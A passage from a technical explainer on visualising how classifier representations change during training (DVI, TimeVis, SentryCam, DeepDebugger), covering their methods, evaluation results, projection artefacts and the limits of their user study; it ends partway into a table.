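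Pr(C_i, C_j) = α · scarcity(C_i, C_j) + (1 − α) · success(C_i, C_j)

Scarcity is how far the pair's number of boundary points falls below the average for all pairs, and success is the share of earlier attempts that worked. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.8, which strongly favours pairs with few points. They generate one boundary point for every ten training examples. CIFAR-10 therefore gets 5,000 points, or about 111 for each of its 45 pairs of classes. A dataset of the same size with 100 classes has 4,950 pairs, so each pair would get about one point.

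### UMAP and the neighbour graph

DVI arranges the dots with the loss function from UMAP. *UMAP* (2018) describes a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then positions the points as if the links were springs.

The strength of the link from point i to its neighbour j is

p_{j|i} = exp(−(d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d is the distance between the points and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The link to the nearest neighbour therefore always has strength 1. UMAP chooses σ_i so that the strengths of a point's k links add up to log₂ k, which gives points in sparse areas links as strong as those in crowded ones. It then combines the two directions, p_ij = p_{j|i} + p_{i|j} − p_{j|i} p_{i|j}. If i's link to j has strength 0.5 and j's link to i has strength 0.2, the combined strength is 0.6.

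On the page, the closeness of two dots is

q_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖^{2b})

which is 1 for dots in the same place and falls towards 0 as they separate. The constants a and b control how tightly dots can pack together. UMAP moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between p and q:

L_umap = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij) + (1 − p_ij) log((1 − p_ij) / (1 − q_ij))

The first part pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Nearly all pairs are unlinked, so UMAP saves time by picking a few at random and treating their link strength as zero.

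t-SNE, an older method, also matches closeness on the page to closeness in the data. But it divides each q_ij by a total over all pairs of dots, so every adjustment depends on the whole dataset. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, point out that this makes it awkward to train a neural network with t-SNE's loss, because networks learn from small batches. UMAP's loss needs only a few pairs at a time. They used it to train an encoder that outputs the positions, where ordinary UMAP moves each dot separately. A trained encoder can place a new example immediately, and DVI's is of this kind.

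DVI changes UMAP mainly by adding the boundary points to the graph. It links each example to its k nearest examples and its k nearest boundary points, and links each boundary point to its k nearest boundary points. The layout then depends partly on the boundary and on where each example lies relative to it.

### Reconstruction, continuity and the total loss

The decoder learns from a reconstruction loss. Writing x̂_i for ψ(φ(x_i)) and m for one of the h numbers in a representation,

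L_rec = (1/Nh) Σ_i Σ_m (1 + grad_i^m)^β (x_i^m − x̂_i^m)²

grad_i^m = |∂g_top1/∂x_i^m| + |∂g_top2/∂x_i^m|

The gradient term measures how strongly the m-th number affects the two highest logits. Those logits determine the predicted class and whether the point lies on the boundary, so the loss penalises errors more heavily in numbers that strongly affect them. Yang and colleagues set β to 1, so an error in a number with a gradient term of 1 counts twice as much as the same error in a number with a gradient term of 0. In a ResNet-18, g is a single linear layer, so these gradients are the layer's weights for the two classes.

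For continuity, DVI starts each visualisation model from the weights of the previous one and penalises changes to them:

L_t = (1/N) Σ_i S_i · ‖W_t − W_{t−1}‖²

W_t contains all the weights of the encoder and decoder at epoch t. The squared change is the same for every example, so the loss is this change multiplied by the average share of neighbours kept. The penalty is weak early in training, when neighbourhoods change quickly, and strong once they settle. It cannot treat a few fast-moving examples differently from a settled majority. Yang, Lin and colleagues found in *Temporality Spatialization* that DVI's frames can still show false movement.

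The total loss is

L_total = 1.0 · L_umap + 1.0 · L_rec + 0.3 · L_t

with the last term left out for the first checkpoint. The three losses have different natural scales, so the numbers 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3 do not show how much each one contributes.

### How well the pictures match the network

Yang and colleagues tested DVI on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the subject model. They compared it with t-SNE, UMAP and principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most. They measured the spatial properties at the first, middle and last epochs.

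t-SNE was clearly the best at preserving neighbours among the training examples. It cannot place an example it was not fitted to, however, and has no way to decode a position, so it cannot colour the background. It also did poorly on boundary neighbours. UMAP was about as good as DVI at preserving neighbours and at returning a representation with the same predicted class. DVI was much better on boundary neighbours, even though UMAP received the same boundary points. PCA did worse than both on all three measures.

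Even the "best" preservation of neighbours leaves many errors. The charts for k = 15 show how many neighbours are preserved. In the follow-up paper by Yang and colleagues, which measured DVI again, the highest mark on that axis is 4, so DVI seems to keep well under half of an example's 15 nearest neighbours. This is far better than chance, since two random sets of 15 from 50,000 images would share 0.0045 images on average. But most of the dots nearest a given dot are probably not its closest neighbours in the network. Better training may not fix this. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that for many kinds of data, no projection to a fixed, small number of dimensions can preserve neighbourhoods.

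The comparison with DeepView used only 1,000 training and 200 test images, because DeepView is too slow for more. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times. DeepView preserved far fewer neighbours on the test images than on the training images, and its decoded points often had a different predicted class from the originals.

To test temporal continuity, Yang and colleagues compared DVI with UMAP and with a version of DVI that lacked the temporal loss. All three methods started each epoch's model from the previous epoch's model. The table below lists the correlations on the training images, where lower is better. Its last row comes from the follow-up paper.

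| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | −0.453 | −0.581 | −0.622 |
| DVI without temporal loss | −0.442 | −0.463 | −0.291 |
| DVI | −0.463 | −0.609 | −0.626 |
| DVI, measured again | −0.240 | −0.470 | −0.318 |

The temporal loss made a large difference on Fashion-MNIST but very little on CIFAR-10. DVI's lead over UMAP is at most 0.03 here, which could easily be noise. The repeat measurements are much weaker than the originals, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they are close to the earlier results without the temporal loss. So the evidence that DVI draws boundaries better than UMAP is considerably stronger than the evidence that it is better at continuity.

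Yang and Dong (2024), in *Neural Surveillance*, tested DVI on harder data and compared it with SentryCam, their own newer tool. For a vision transformer (an image classifier with a different design from ResNet) trained on CIFAR-100, DVI's decoder failed to reconstruct the representations. DVI has so few boundary points for each pair of classes that CIFAR-100 would be difficult for it anyway, though Yang and Dong don't test whether this caused the failure. On Food101, which has photographs of 101 dishes, DVI squeezed a ResNet-50's examples into one long cluster. Yet it scored better than SentryCam on a measure of how well the picture preserves movement over time, so a good score on that measure doesn't guarantee a usable picture.

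### What the pictures cost

Yang and colleagues give these times, in seconds, for one CIFAR-10 checkpoint:

| Method | Training | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| DVI | 792.8 | 0.016 |
| UMAP | 50.2 | 1,819.6 |
| t-SNE | 207.8 | not possible |
| PCA | 0.8 | 0.035 |
| DVI, 1,000 images | 19.8 | 0.004 |
| DeepView, 1,000 images | 1,305.2 | 563.5 |

The text of the same paper gives different drawing times, about 0.002 seconds for DVI and 16.8 seconds for UMAP. By either set of times, UMAP is thousands of times slower, because it has no trained decoder and computes each inverse projection separately.

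DVI does nearly all its work in advance. At 793 seconds per checkpoint, preparing a 200-epoch run would take about 44 hours, and a programmer can't train the visualisation models in parallel because each one starts from the previous one. Later measurements are lower, at about 314 seconds per epoch in the follow-up paper (50,212 seconds for 160 CIFAR-10 epochs) and about 113 seconds from Yang and Dong. Yang and Dong's ResNet-18 took 10.6 seconds to train for one epoch, so drawing an epoch still took more than ten times as long as training it. If a programmer doesn't need a smooth animation, drawing only selected checkpoints is a sensible way to save time.

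### Distances, gaps and islands

The axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning, and the distances between clusters are unreliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters, even with methods that do not preserve them.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE picture cannot show how well separated the clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the picture unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 makes them 100 and 108, which correspond to distances of 10 and about 10.4. t-SNE can draw the same picture for both sets of distances, even though the clusters in the second are barely separated.

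UMAP has a similar weakness. Its link strengths depend on d − ρ_i, so adding a constant to every distance does not change them. DVI uses the same formula, so a wide gap between two classes in a DVI picture is weak evidence that the network separates them widely.

Projections can also misplace outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. Their proofs don't cover DVI, but a debugger's user should still watch for this problem, because a faulty example may well be an outlier. The safest check is to look up the example's nearest neighbours in the original 512 dimensions.

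Repeating the projection helps only partly. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from run to run, which at least warns the user. On others, the projection is very stable even though the method is fitting noise.

The coloured regions show the network's predictions only on a two-dimensional surface within the 512-dimensional space, because a decoder with two inputs can't reach the rest. Two regions that look separate on the page may join elsewhere in the space. *ShapDBM* (2026), which studies such maps drawn from the original data, warns that a poor projection can break a class into fragments and make a sound classifier look faulty. A small island of one class inside another may be a sign of overfitting, but if it contains no dots, it may exist only in the decoder's output.

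## Making movement between epochs trustworthy

When a programmer plays DVI's pictures as an animation, a dot may move because the network now represents the example differently. It may also move because DVI trained a new visualisation model for that frame, and the new model places the same representation somewhere else. In *Temporality Spatialization* (2022), Yang and colleagues call a movement "unfaithful" when it comes from the projection alone. Such movement can easily mislead, because it may make a dot shift around near a boundary, just as it would if the example were hard for the network to classify.

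### False and missing movement in DVI

Yang and colleagues looked at epochs 97 to 100 of a ResNet-18's training on CIFAR-10. Loss and accuracy had levelled off by then, and almost every example kept its nearest neighbours from one epoch to the next, but DVI's frames still changed. One dot moved back and forth, although the example's representation and neighbours stayed the same. Between epochs 99 and 100, a new region for birds appeared next to the region for cats. The bird images in it were no closer to the cat images in representation space than before, though a user might conclude from the picture that the network had begun to confuse some birds with cats.

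DVI can also miss real movement. In a Fashion-MNIST run, one example lay inside another class's cluster at epoch 40, then moved to the boundary and joined its own class over the next few epochs. DVI's frames did not show this movement.

Both errors come from the way DVI connects epochs. Retraining the visualisation model for each epoch involves random choices that shift the dots. The penalty on weight changes limits this shifting, but its strength depends on the average share of neighbours that examples keep between epochs. If 99% of the examples keep all their neighbours and 1% lose all of theirs, the average is 0.99, and DVI holds its weights almost as firmly as if nothing had moved. A moving example still gives the encoder a new input, so its dot can move even when the weights are fixed. But an encoder fitted to the previous epoch may barely respond to the direction in which the example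 is moving, and the penalty limits how much it adapts. A weaker penalty would hide less real movement but allow more false movement.

Fitting a separate t-SNE or UMAP layout to each epoch makes movement less trustworthy, because each layout can come out rotated or mirrored. *NeuroMapper* (2022), a browser tool that can display 40,000 examples at once, uses AlignedUMAP instead. This version of UMAP lays out several epochs together and keeps each example in a similar place in all of them. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (Prasad et al., 2024) proposes a similarly aligned version of t-SNE for generative models. Alignment makes an animation much easier to follow. But a method that pulls each dot towards its last position can also hide a real jump, so the network may have changed even when the dots barely move.

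### TimeVis: one projection for the whole run

TimeVis, which Yang and colleagues built to fix DVI's errors, trains a single encoder and decoder for all epochs. It first pools the representations from every checkpoint. For 160 epochs of CIFAR-10, this gives 8 million points, 160 for each example.

TimeVis then links these points in a graph. Within an epoch, it links each example to its k nearest neighbours, as UMAP does. Across epochs, it links each version of an example to the k other versions of the same example that are nearest in representation space. If an example at epoch 150 has returned to where it was at epoch 100, TimeVis can link those two versions and skip the ones between. A window W limits how far apart in time the linked versions can be. Yang and colleagues set W to the length of the run, which allows links between versions up to half a run apart.

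Training on 8 million points would take too long, so TimeVis thins each epoch's examples before linking the epochs. It picks a few examples at random and counts every example within a radius r of a chosen one as covered. It then adds examples from the uncovered areas until it has covered a set share of the data. If it covered all the data, a theorem from topology would guarantee that thinning changes the distances at which the main clusters merge by at most 2r.

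Yang and colleagues set the required share below 100% because outliers can distort this measure of coverage. TimeVis may therefore omit outliers from the graph, which is a drawback for debugging. The encoder can still plot an omitted example, but it was not trained on that example.

Finally, TimeVis adds boundary points, as DVI does, and trains the encoder and decoder on the linked pairs. It needs no separate continuity penalty because the links across epochs already pull the versions of an example together.

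To draw epoch t, TimeVis places a dot for each example at φ(xᵗ), where xᵗ is the example's representation at that epoch. It colours each position y by the class that the final layer at epoch t assigns to the decoded vector ψ(y). The encoder φ is the same for every frame, so an example with the same representation at two epochs appears in the same place. The decoder ψ is also fixed, so a region can appear or change shape only if the network's final layer has changed.

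This does not rule out all errors. The encoder can turn a tiny change in a representation into a visible one, or place two very different representations at the same spot. Each position also decodes to the same vector at every epoch, even though the representations drawn there at epoch 1 and epoch 160 may differ a lot. The colour behind a dot can therefore still be wrong.

### How TimeVis compares with DVI

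Yang and colleagues introduced two measures of how faithfully a picture shows an example's path. The local measure takes one version of an example, finds its five nearest versions at other epochs, and counts how many are also among the five nearest in the picture. The global measure ranks all the other versions by distance, once in representation space and once in the picture, and compares the rankings with Kendall's τ. To compute τ, count the pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, subtract the number that aren't, and divide by the total number of pairs. If the true order is 1, 2, 3 and the picture's order is 1, 3, 2, two pairs agree and one does not, so τ is 1/3.

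TimeVis did better than DVI on both measures, and its lead on the global measure was largest late in training. The difference on the local measure was highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵), but with this many examples even a small difference would be. The local measure also counts the same kind of neighbours that TimeVis trains on, whereas DVI uses at most two epochs at a time.

The savings in time are much easier to judge. These are the times in seconds for a whole run:

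| Dataset | Epochs | TimeVis, building the graph | TimeVis, training | TimeVis, total | DVI, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 2,573 | 1,462 | 4,035 | 50,212 |
| MNIST | 20 | 315 | 236 | 551 | 9,563 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 724 | 657 | 1,381 | 22,985 |

TimeVis was 12 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 17 times faster on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 25 seconds per epoch.

TimeVis and DVI were about equally good at preserving neighbours within an epoch and at decoding a representation to the right class. DVI was better at preserving boundary neighbours, which Yang and colleagues say TimeVis should improve. A user who mainly wants to know which examples lie near which boundary may therefore still prefer DVI for a few selected checkpoints.

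The results for continuity between consecutive epochs are mixed. Yang and colleagues measured this for DVI by the correlation between neighbours kept and distance moved, where lower is better. On this measure, TimeVis scored slightly better than DVI on CIFAR-10 (−0.268 against −0.240) and MNIST (−0.542 against −0.470), but worse on Fashion-MNIST (−0.162 against −0.318).

The paper does not explain the poor result on Fashion-MNIST. One possible reason is that the tools define real movement differently. If a whole class drifts across representation space together, every example keeps its neighbours, so the continuity measure gives a better score to a picture in which the dots stay still. TimeVis compares each example with its own earlier positions, so it tends to draw the drift. Movement relative to the neighbours is usually more useful for finding odd examples, because a shift shared by a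 whole class does not single out any of its members.

code-philia's *DynaVis* is open-source code with a similar aim, to capture accurately how representations change during training. It uses the same software environment as TimeVis and also has modules for spatial and temporal graphs. The documentation mentions a paper without naming it and gives no measurements, so there is no good basis yet for preferring DynaVis to TimeVis.

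### SentryCam: drawing during training

TimeVis can only start after training ends. Yang and Dong designed SentryCam to draw checkpoints during training, so that a programmer can stop a run that is going wrong. They also wanted a tool that doesn't need its settings chosen by hand for each new dataset, as TimeVis does.

For each new checkpoint, SentryCam trains a visualisation model on the current representations and those from 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on epochs earlier. At epoch 200, the earlier epochs are 198, 196, 192, 184, 168, 136 and 72, which makes seven instead of 199. Recent epochs help to keep the animation smooth, and distant ones show slow changes. This saves computation but not much storage, because later models use different earlier epochs. The model for epoch 201, for example, uses epoch 73.

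SentryCam uses cosine similarity for the links between epochs, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Yang and Dong chose it because they think raw distances between representations from different epochs mean little. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, are 5 units apart but have a cosine similarity of 1. If training lengthens every representation without changing its direction, SentryCam won't register the movement that a distance-based method would.

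Cosine similarity solves only part of the problem. Suppose two units swap roles, so that an example's vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the final layer swaps its weights to match. Every prediction and every distance between examples stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0. A sudden swap is unlikely in ordinary training, but slow rotation could have the same effect over many epochs. Yang and Dong also describe the similarity as lying between 0 and 1. This is true for a ResNet, whose representations contain no negative numbers, but a vision transformer's representations can contain them, so the similarity can be negative.

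Mixing epochs also causes a problem for the batch normalisation in the encoder and decoder, because the batch statistics it relies on shift as the subject model trains. SentryCam therefore adds group normalisation, which rescales each input by its own values, before the encoder's first batch normalisation and the decoder's last.

To save time, SentryCam also removes examples at random before it trains the visualisation model. Yang and Dong found that the pictures get worse slowly as more examples are removed, then suddenly beyond a certain point. They use the density of the remaining examples to decide when to stop. A binary search finds the share to remove to within 10% in at most four steps, and each step averages the density over three random removals. Random removal thins rare groups as much as common ones, so a group of 20 examples may have almost no influence on the layout.

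The next table shows the average delay, in seconds, between saving a checkpoint and having its picture. For TimeVis, the table gives the time it takes once training has finished.

| Network and dataset | One training epoch | SentryCam | TimeVis | DVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 65.7 | 5,083 | 12,374 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16.0 | 61.3 | 7,180 | 14,648 |
| ResNet-50, Food101 | 237.6 | 234.6 | 8,889 | 5,171 |
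| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 27.8 | 67.2 | 8,269 | 14,863 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 50.6 | 66.1 | 7,254 | 17,058 |
| Vision transformer, Food101 | 683.2 | 484.1 | 8,855 | 14,341 |

DVI's delays are long because each checkpoint has to wait for the previous one's model. SentryCam's delay is only the time it takes to draw one checkpoint. On Food101, SentryCam finishes drawing before the next checkpoint arrives. On the CIFAR datasets, drawing one checkpoint takes as long as 1.3 to 6.2 epochs of training, so a machine that drew every checkpoint in turn would fall increasingly behind. A programmer would have to skip some checkpoints or draw several in parallel. Drawing all 200 CIFAR-10 epochs of the ResNet-18 would take SentryCam about 13,100 seconds, against 5,083 for TimeVis, so TimeVis is the better choice for that run if training is already over.

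SentryCam matched or beat the other tools at preserving neighbours within an epoch and at decoding representations to the right class. TimeVis failed to reconstruct the ResNet-50's representations on Food101, but SentryCam had no such failure on any of the six combinations. On the global measure of an example's path, SentryCam was about as good as TimeVis, and both were usually well ahead of DVI, except for the ResNet-50 on Food101, where DVI's picture collapsed. The measure compares each example only with its own other versions, so a picture that gets the order of epochs right can score well even if it gets the relations between examples wrong.

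### Reading forgetting from the pictures

Yang and Dong also tried SentryCam on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and may forget the earlier ones. They trained a small network on MNIST digits in five stages, with new digits at each stage. In one version, the network only had to classify each digit as odd or even. They compared experience replay, which keeps training the network on some old examples, with FROMP, which penalises changes that would undo earlier learning.

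In the odd-or-even pictures, the digits from stage 1 looked the most blurred, and those from stage 4 still formed clear clusters. Yang and Dong conclude that the networks had forgotten stage 1 the most. Their accuracy figures, in percent, only partly agree:

| Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 94.3 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 97.2 | 99.3 |
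| FROMP | 60.8 | 93.1 | 60.7 | 97.7 | 99.3 |

The network did much worse on stage 3 than on stage 1 with experience replay, but equally badly on both with FROMP. A blurred cluster is therefore not a reliable sign of forgetting. The network may still separate odd digits from even along a direction the picture does not show.

In another version, the network had to name the digit, and Yang and Dong looked at how well it separated digits from later stages. The pictures showed partial separation for experience replay and almost complete overlap for FROMP. Here the accuracy figures agree with the pictures, averaging 88.0% for experience replay and 75.1% for FROMP.

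### Spirals and jumps that t-SNE created

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show how convincing a false pattern can be. They tracked whole language models instead of single examples, describing each Pythia checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gives to a fixed set of 10,000 texts. In this space, the squared distance between two checkpoints approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much their predictions differ. They then used t-SNE to draw the paths of five model sizes.

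In three dimensions, the later part of training looked like a spiral. An early version of the paper reported the spiral as a finding, with a period of 12,000 to 30,000 training steps depending on the model's size. For the revised version, Kishino and colleagues redrew the path of the 2.8-billion-weight model with different values of t-SNE's perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours it considers for each point. The period grew as they raised the perplexity from 20 to 50. A real cycle would have kept its period, since the training run was the same each time, and they now regard the spiral as mainly an artefact.

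The paths of the two largest models also had jumps in the two-dimensional pictures, but not in three dimensions. A theorem about projections suggests why. Almost every smooth map from a d-dimensional set into n dimensions keeps different points apart if n is greater than 2d. A line has d = 1, so three dimensions are enough, but in two dimensions the line may have to cross itself. t-SNE tends to push overlapping points apart, which can break the line in two. Kishino and colleagues treat this argument as a rough guide, since the theorem does not cover t-SNE. They also estimate that the path is so heavily folded that it behaves like a set of about ten dimensions, so a three-dimensional picture can mislead as well.

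t-SNE had drawn the paths of the five model sizes apart, but when Kishino and colleagues used PCA instead, the paths largely overlapped in the leading components. Measurements in the original space were more dependable. For instance, the distances between successive sets of weights showed that one checkpoint, at step 116,000 of the model with 1 billion weights, was abnormally far from the neighboring checkpoints. The researchers suspect that the file was saved incorrectly, and they left it out.

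### Checking a movement

The most direct way to check a dot's movement between two epochs is to go back to the recorded representations. The programmer computes the distance between the example's two representations and the share of its nearest neighbours that it kept. Both take little compute for a single example. Whether a distance counts as large depends on how far other examples moved between the same two epochs.

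| Distance between representations | Neighbours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Mostly kept | The projection created the movement |
| Large | Mostly lost | The example moved relative to the others |
| Large | Mostly kept | A group of examples, or the whole space, moved together |
| Small | Mostly lost | The neighbours moved, or they were nearly equally far away and small changes reordered them |

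The same check works for dots that stay still. A programmer who listed the examples whose representations changed most, and then looked for their dots, would have found the Fashion-MNIST example whose movement DVI missed. When a new region appears, the programmer can check whether the recorded predictions changed for the examples inside it. If none did, or if the region contains no examples, there is little reason to believe the region reflects a change in how the network treats the data.

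Varying the projection's settings is also worthwhile, as the spiral showed. For DVI and TimeVis, the obvious setting to vary is k, the number of neighbours in the graph. Projecting into three dimensions can show whether a jump comes from a lack of space in two.

Repeating the projection with a new random seed shows roughly how much the dots move by chance. The new layout may be rotated or mirrored, so comparing each dot's neighbours is better than comparing coordinates. A movement that appears in only one of five repeats is probably due to chance, and even one that appears in all five may not be real.

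An even simpler test for DVI is to give it the same checkpoint twice, as if it were two epochs. The network has not changed, so any movement between the two frames is false. A dot in the real animation must move farther than this before its movement deserves attention. TimeVis would pass automatically because it uses one encoder for both frames.

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024), which draws the internal states of recurrent networks, uses accuracy and loss as an independent check. Large changes in the picture between epochs coincided with changes in both, which is good evidence that the picture reflects real changes in the network. But this check cannot confirm the path of a single dot. A network can also reorganise its representations while its loss stays flat, so movement that the check doesn't confirm may still be real.

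## DeepDebugger: recommending which examples to inspect

All these checks work on one dot at a time, so a programmer first has to decide which dots to check. At ten frames per second, the animation of a 200-epoch run lasts 20 seconds. Watching it once for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 278 hours.

Watching all the dots at once doesn't work either. If each dot is 4 pixels wide, 50,000 of them would fill 63% of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel canvas if none overlapped, but in practice they cluster and hide one another. Many events are also very short. The lapses that Daga and Ramu measured typically last up to two epochs, or a fifth of a second at this speed.

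*DeepDebugger* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds recommendations to the animation. It ranks examples by how abnormal they seem, shows the user the most suspicious ones, and revises the ranking based on the user's feedback.

### A debugging session

Suppose a programmer wants to know why a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 keeps confusing cats with dogs. The first step is to collect the recordings. According to the instructions supplied with the *TimeVis* code (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the programmer needs one folder per epoch, containing the network's weights and a list of index numbers for the training examples. The training data, the test data and the code that defines the network go in separate files. TimeVis then generates further files for each epoch, including one for the boundary points.

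In Yang and colleagues' DeepDebugger, the programmer next chooses whether to draw the run with DVI, TimeVis or their own method. DVI takes much longer, but TimeVis may need more than one attempt on a new dataset, because the best balance between arranging the dots well and decoding them accurately varies between datasets.

Once the animation is ready, the programmer opens it in the tool's interface and asks for recommendations. DeepDebugger suggests examples that look suspicious, or that someone should label or relabel. The programmer looks at the images, gives feedback on the suggestions and receives new suggestions. Debuggers for ordinary programs have used similar feedback for years. In some, the programmer marks intermediate values as right or wrong, and the tool uses those marks to narrow down where the fault is.

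Feedback on a classifier is less clear-cut, because an odd trajectory may not be a fault. For example, of two images labelled "dog", one might show a cat and the other a dog from an unusual angle. Both dots might stay among the cats for most of training and move to the dogs near the end, when the network memorises them. A programmer looking for wrong labels would accept the first image and reject the second, while someone collecting hard examples for a new test set would do the opposite. No fixed ranking can suit both, which is a good reason to let users correct it.

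Suppose the programmer finds 200 mislabelled cats and corrects them. To find out whether the wrong labels caused the confusion, the programmer has to train the classifier again. Going by the times Yang and Dong measured for a ResNet-18, 200 epochs of training take about 35 minutes, and a new TimeVis animation takes another 85. The animation is optional, since the programmer can check whether the correction helped by counting the cats and dogs that the new network confuses in the test set.

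### What an abnormality ranking can find

DeepDebugger ranks examples by how abnormal their training dynamics are and by the model's predictions. The two kinds of information complement each other. Training dynamics can single out an example that the network keeps moving from one class to another, even if its final prediction matches the label. But they would be of little help in finding a mislabelled cat that the network places firmly among the cats throughout training, because its dot behaves just like those of the cats around it. In that case, only the conflict between the prediction and the label looks wrong.

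An abnormal example is not necessarily faulty. A dataset may contain only a few photographs of hairless cats, all correctly labelled, and their trajectories could look very different from those of other cat photographs. Removing them would make the network worse at recognising hairless cats, so the programmer should look at each recommended image before changing or deleting anything.

Common faults cause the opposite problem. If an annotator labelled a fifth of the trucks in CIFAR-10 as cars, the 1,000 mislabelled images might have very similar trajectories, and a method that looks for rare movement could treat them as a normal group. The network's predictions may help if it has not yet memorised the wrong labels. Looking at the recommended images together also helps, because several trucks labelled as cars in a short list suggest a systematic mistake that the programmer can search for directly.

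The recommendations also depend on the quality of the two-dimensional drawing. Yang and colleagues report that DeepDebugger detects most of the abnormal movement of training examples in this drawing. False movement of the kind they found in DVI might put an ordinary example on the list, and movement that the projection hides might keep a suspicious one off it. TimeVis is therefore the safer choice for this purpose.

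### How accurate the recommendations are

Yang and colleagues tested the recommendations with the kind of animation each of their visualisers produces and found them 5 to 10 times more accurate than the baselines. The experiments cover noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20% and label ratios of 10%, 20% and 30%. The label ratio is presumably the share of examples that already have labels.

An accuracy 5 to 10 times that of the baselines is impressive, but its practical value depends on how accurate the baselines were. If accuracy means the share of recommended examples that the user was looking for, it can't exceed 100%, so a baseline that DeepDebugger beats tenfold must have an accuracy of 10% or less, and one it beats fivefold, 20% or less. The table shows what a few possible baselines would imply.

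| Baseline accuracy | Five times as accurate | Ten times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | not possible |

A fivefold improvement could result in a rate of 5% or 50%, so a user might have to look at an average of 20 images to find one of interest, or only two.

The noise rate limits how much a method can improve on random selection. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 10% of randomly selected images will be mislabeled, so no method can find mislabeled images at more than ten times that rate. At a noise rate of 20%, the limit is five times. The largest gains are possible when faults are rare, which is also when a programmer most needs help finding them.

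Detecting "the majority" of abnormal movements is a separate result from accuracy, because it measures how many of the abnormal examples the tool finds, while accuracy measures how many of its suggestions are correct. Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples move abnormally. A tool that flags 1,000 examples, including 300 of those 500, has found the majority, but it has missed 200, and 70% of its suggestions are false alarms. The missed examples matter more to a user who needs a nearly clean dataset, while the false alarms matter more to one who has only an hour to inspect examples.

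Each round of feedback adds 0.015 seconds of computation, so the length of a session depends almost entirely on how quickly the user can judge the images.

### Mistakes in the feedback

People who judge many small images will get some of them wrong. Yang and colleagues tested DeepDebugger with 3%, 5% and 10% of the feedback incorrect and found it resilient at all three levels. A tool that needed perfect feedback would often fail even in a short session, because a user who makes 20 independent judgements has a 46% chance of making at least one mistake at a 3% error rate, 64% at 5% and 88% at 10%.

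Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A user who can't tell a frog from a toad will make the same mistake every time. Ten errors in 100 judgements may largely cancel out if they are scattered, but if they all concern one kind of image, they push the ranking in the same direction. Resilience to a 10% error rate is therefore better evidence that the method tolerates slips of attention than that it tolerates gaps in the user's knowledge.

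Users also need to recognise a fault when they see it. Critics of automatic debuggers for ordinary programs object that many evaluations assume users will do so once the tool points to the faulty line. The same objection applies to tools that recommend training examples. The label "frog" on a photograph of a truck is obviously wrong, but a correct label on a blurred photograph can look as suspicious as an incorrect one. In a specialist field such as medical imaging, only an expert may be able to tell whether a label is correct.

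A programmer can test the recommendations on a particular dataset before relying on them. For example, they can change the labels of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, train the classifier, and count how many of the 500 appear among the first 500 recommendations. A random list would contain about five. Sorting the examples by average margin gives a useful second comparison because it needs no visualisation model. If the first 500 examples in that order include nearly as many of the changed images, the animation is hard to justify for finding wrong labels alone. The test will probably overstate how well both methods find real label errors, since random ones tend to be easier to spot.

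### The user study

To test whether the recommendations help people, Yang and colleagues gave 16 participants two debugging tasks. They also recorded the participants' degrees, deep learning experience, and weekly time spent training and debugging models.

Two versions of the abstract describe the result differently. According to the conference programme, the recommendations saved 18.1% of the completion time "or" improved performance by 20.3%. The abstract that the Association for Computing Machinery published with *DeepDebugger* (2023) has "and" instead. It is safer to assume the weaker claim, "or", which could mean that participants were faster on one task and more successful on the other, whereas "and" suggests that they improved in both ways at once.

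An 18.1% time saving would cut an hour's work to about 49 minutes. That is useful, but far smaller than the gain in recommendation accuracy. The difference isn't surprising, because the user still has to interpret the suspicious examples and decide what went wrong, and a better list does little to speed that up.

With 16 people, the uncertainty is large. Suppose Yang and colleagues had split them into two groups of eight, and completion times within each group had a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The 95% confidence interval for an 18% reduction in time would then run from about 14% more time to 50% less. Having each person work both with and without recommendations would narrow this range by removing some of the differences between people, but participants may then be faster on the second task because of practice.

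A study of 16 people can show that people are able to use the tool, and it would probably detect a very large benefit. It provides little evidence about who benefits, because dividing the participants into beginners and experts leaves about eight of each, and fewer still if only half of each group received recommendations. The two tasks also cover only a few of the ways a classifier can fail.

### Which root causes the recommendations can expose

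The developers list several root causes that a user can investigate with DeepDebugger, along with a way to identify each one:

| Root cause | How to identify it |
|---|---|
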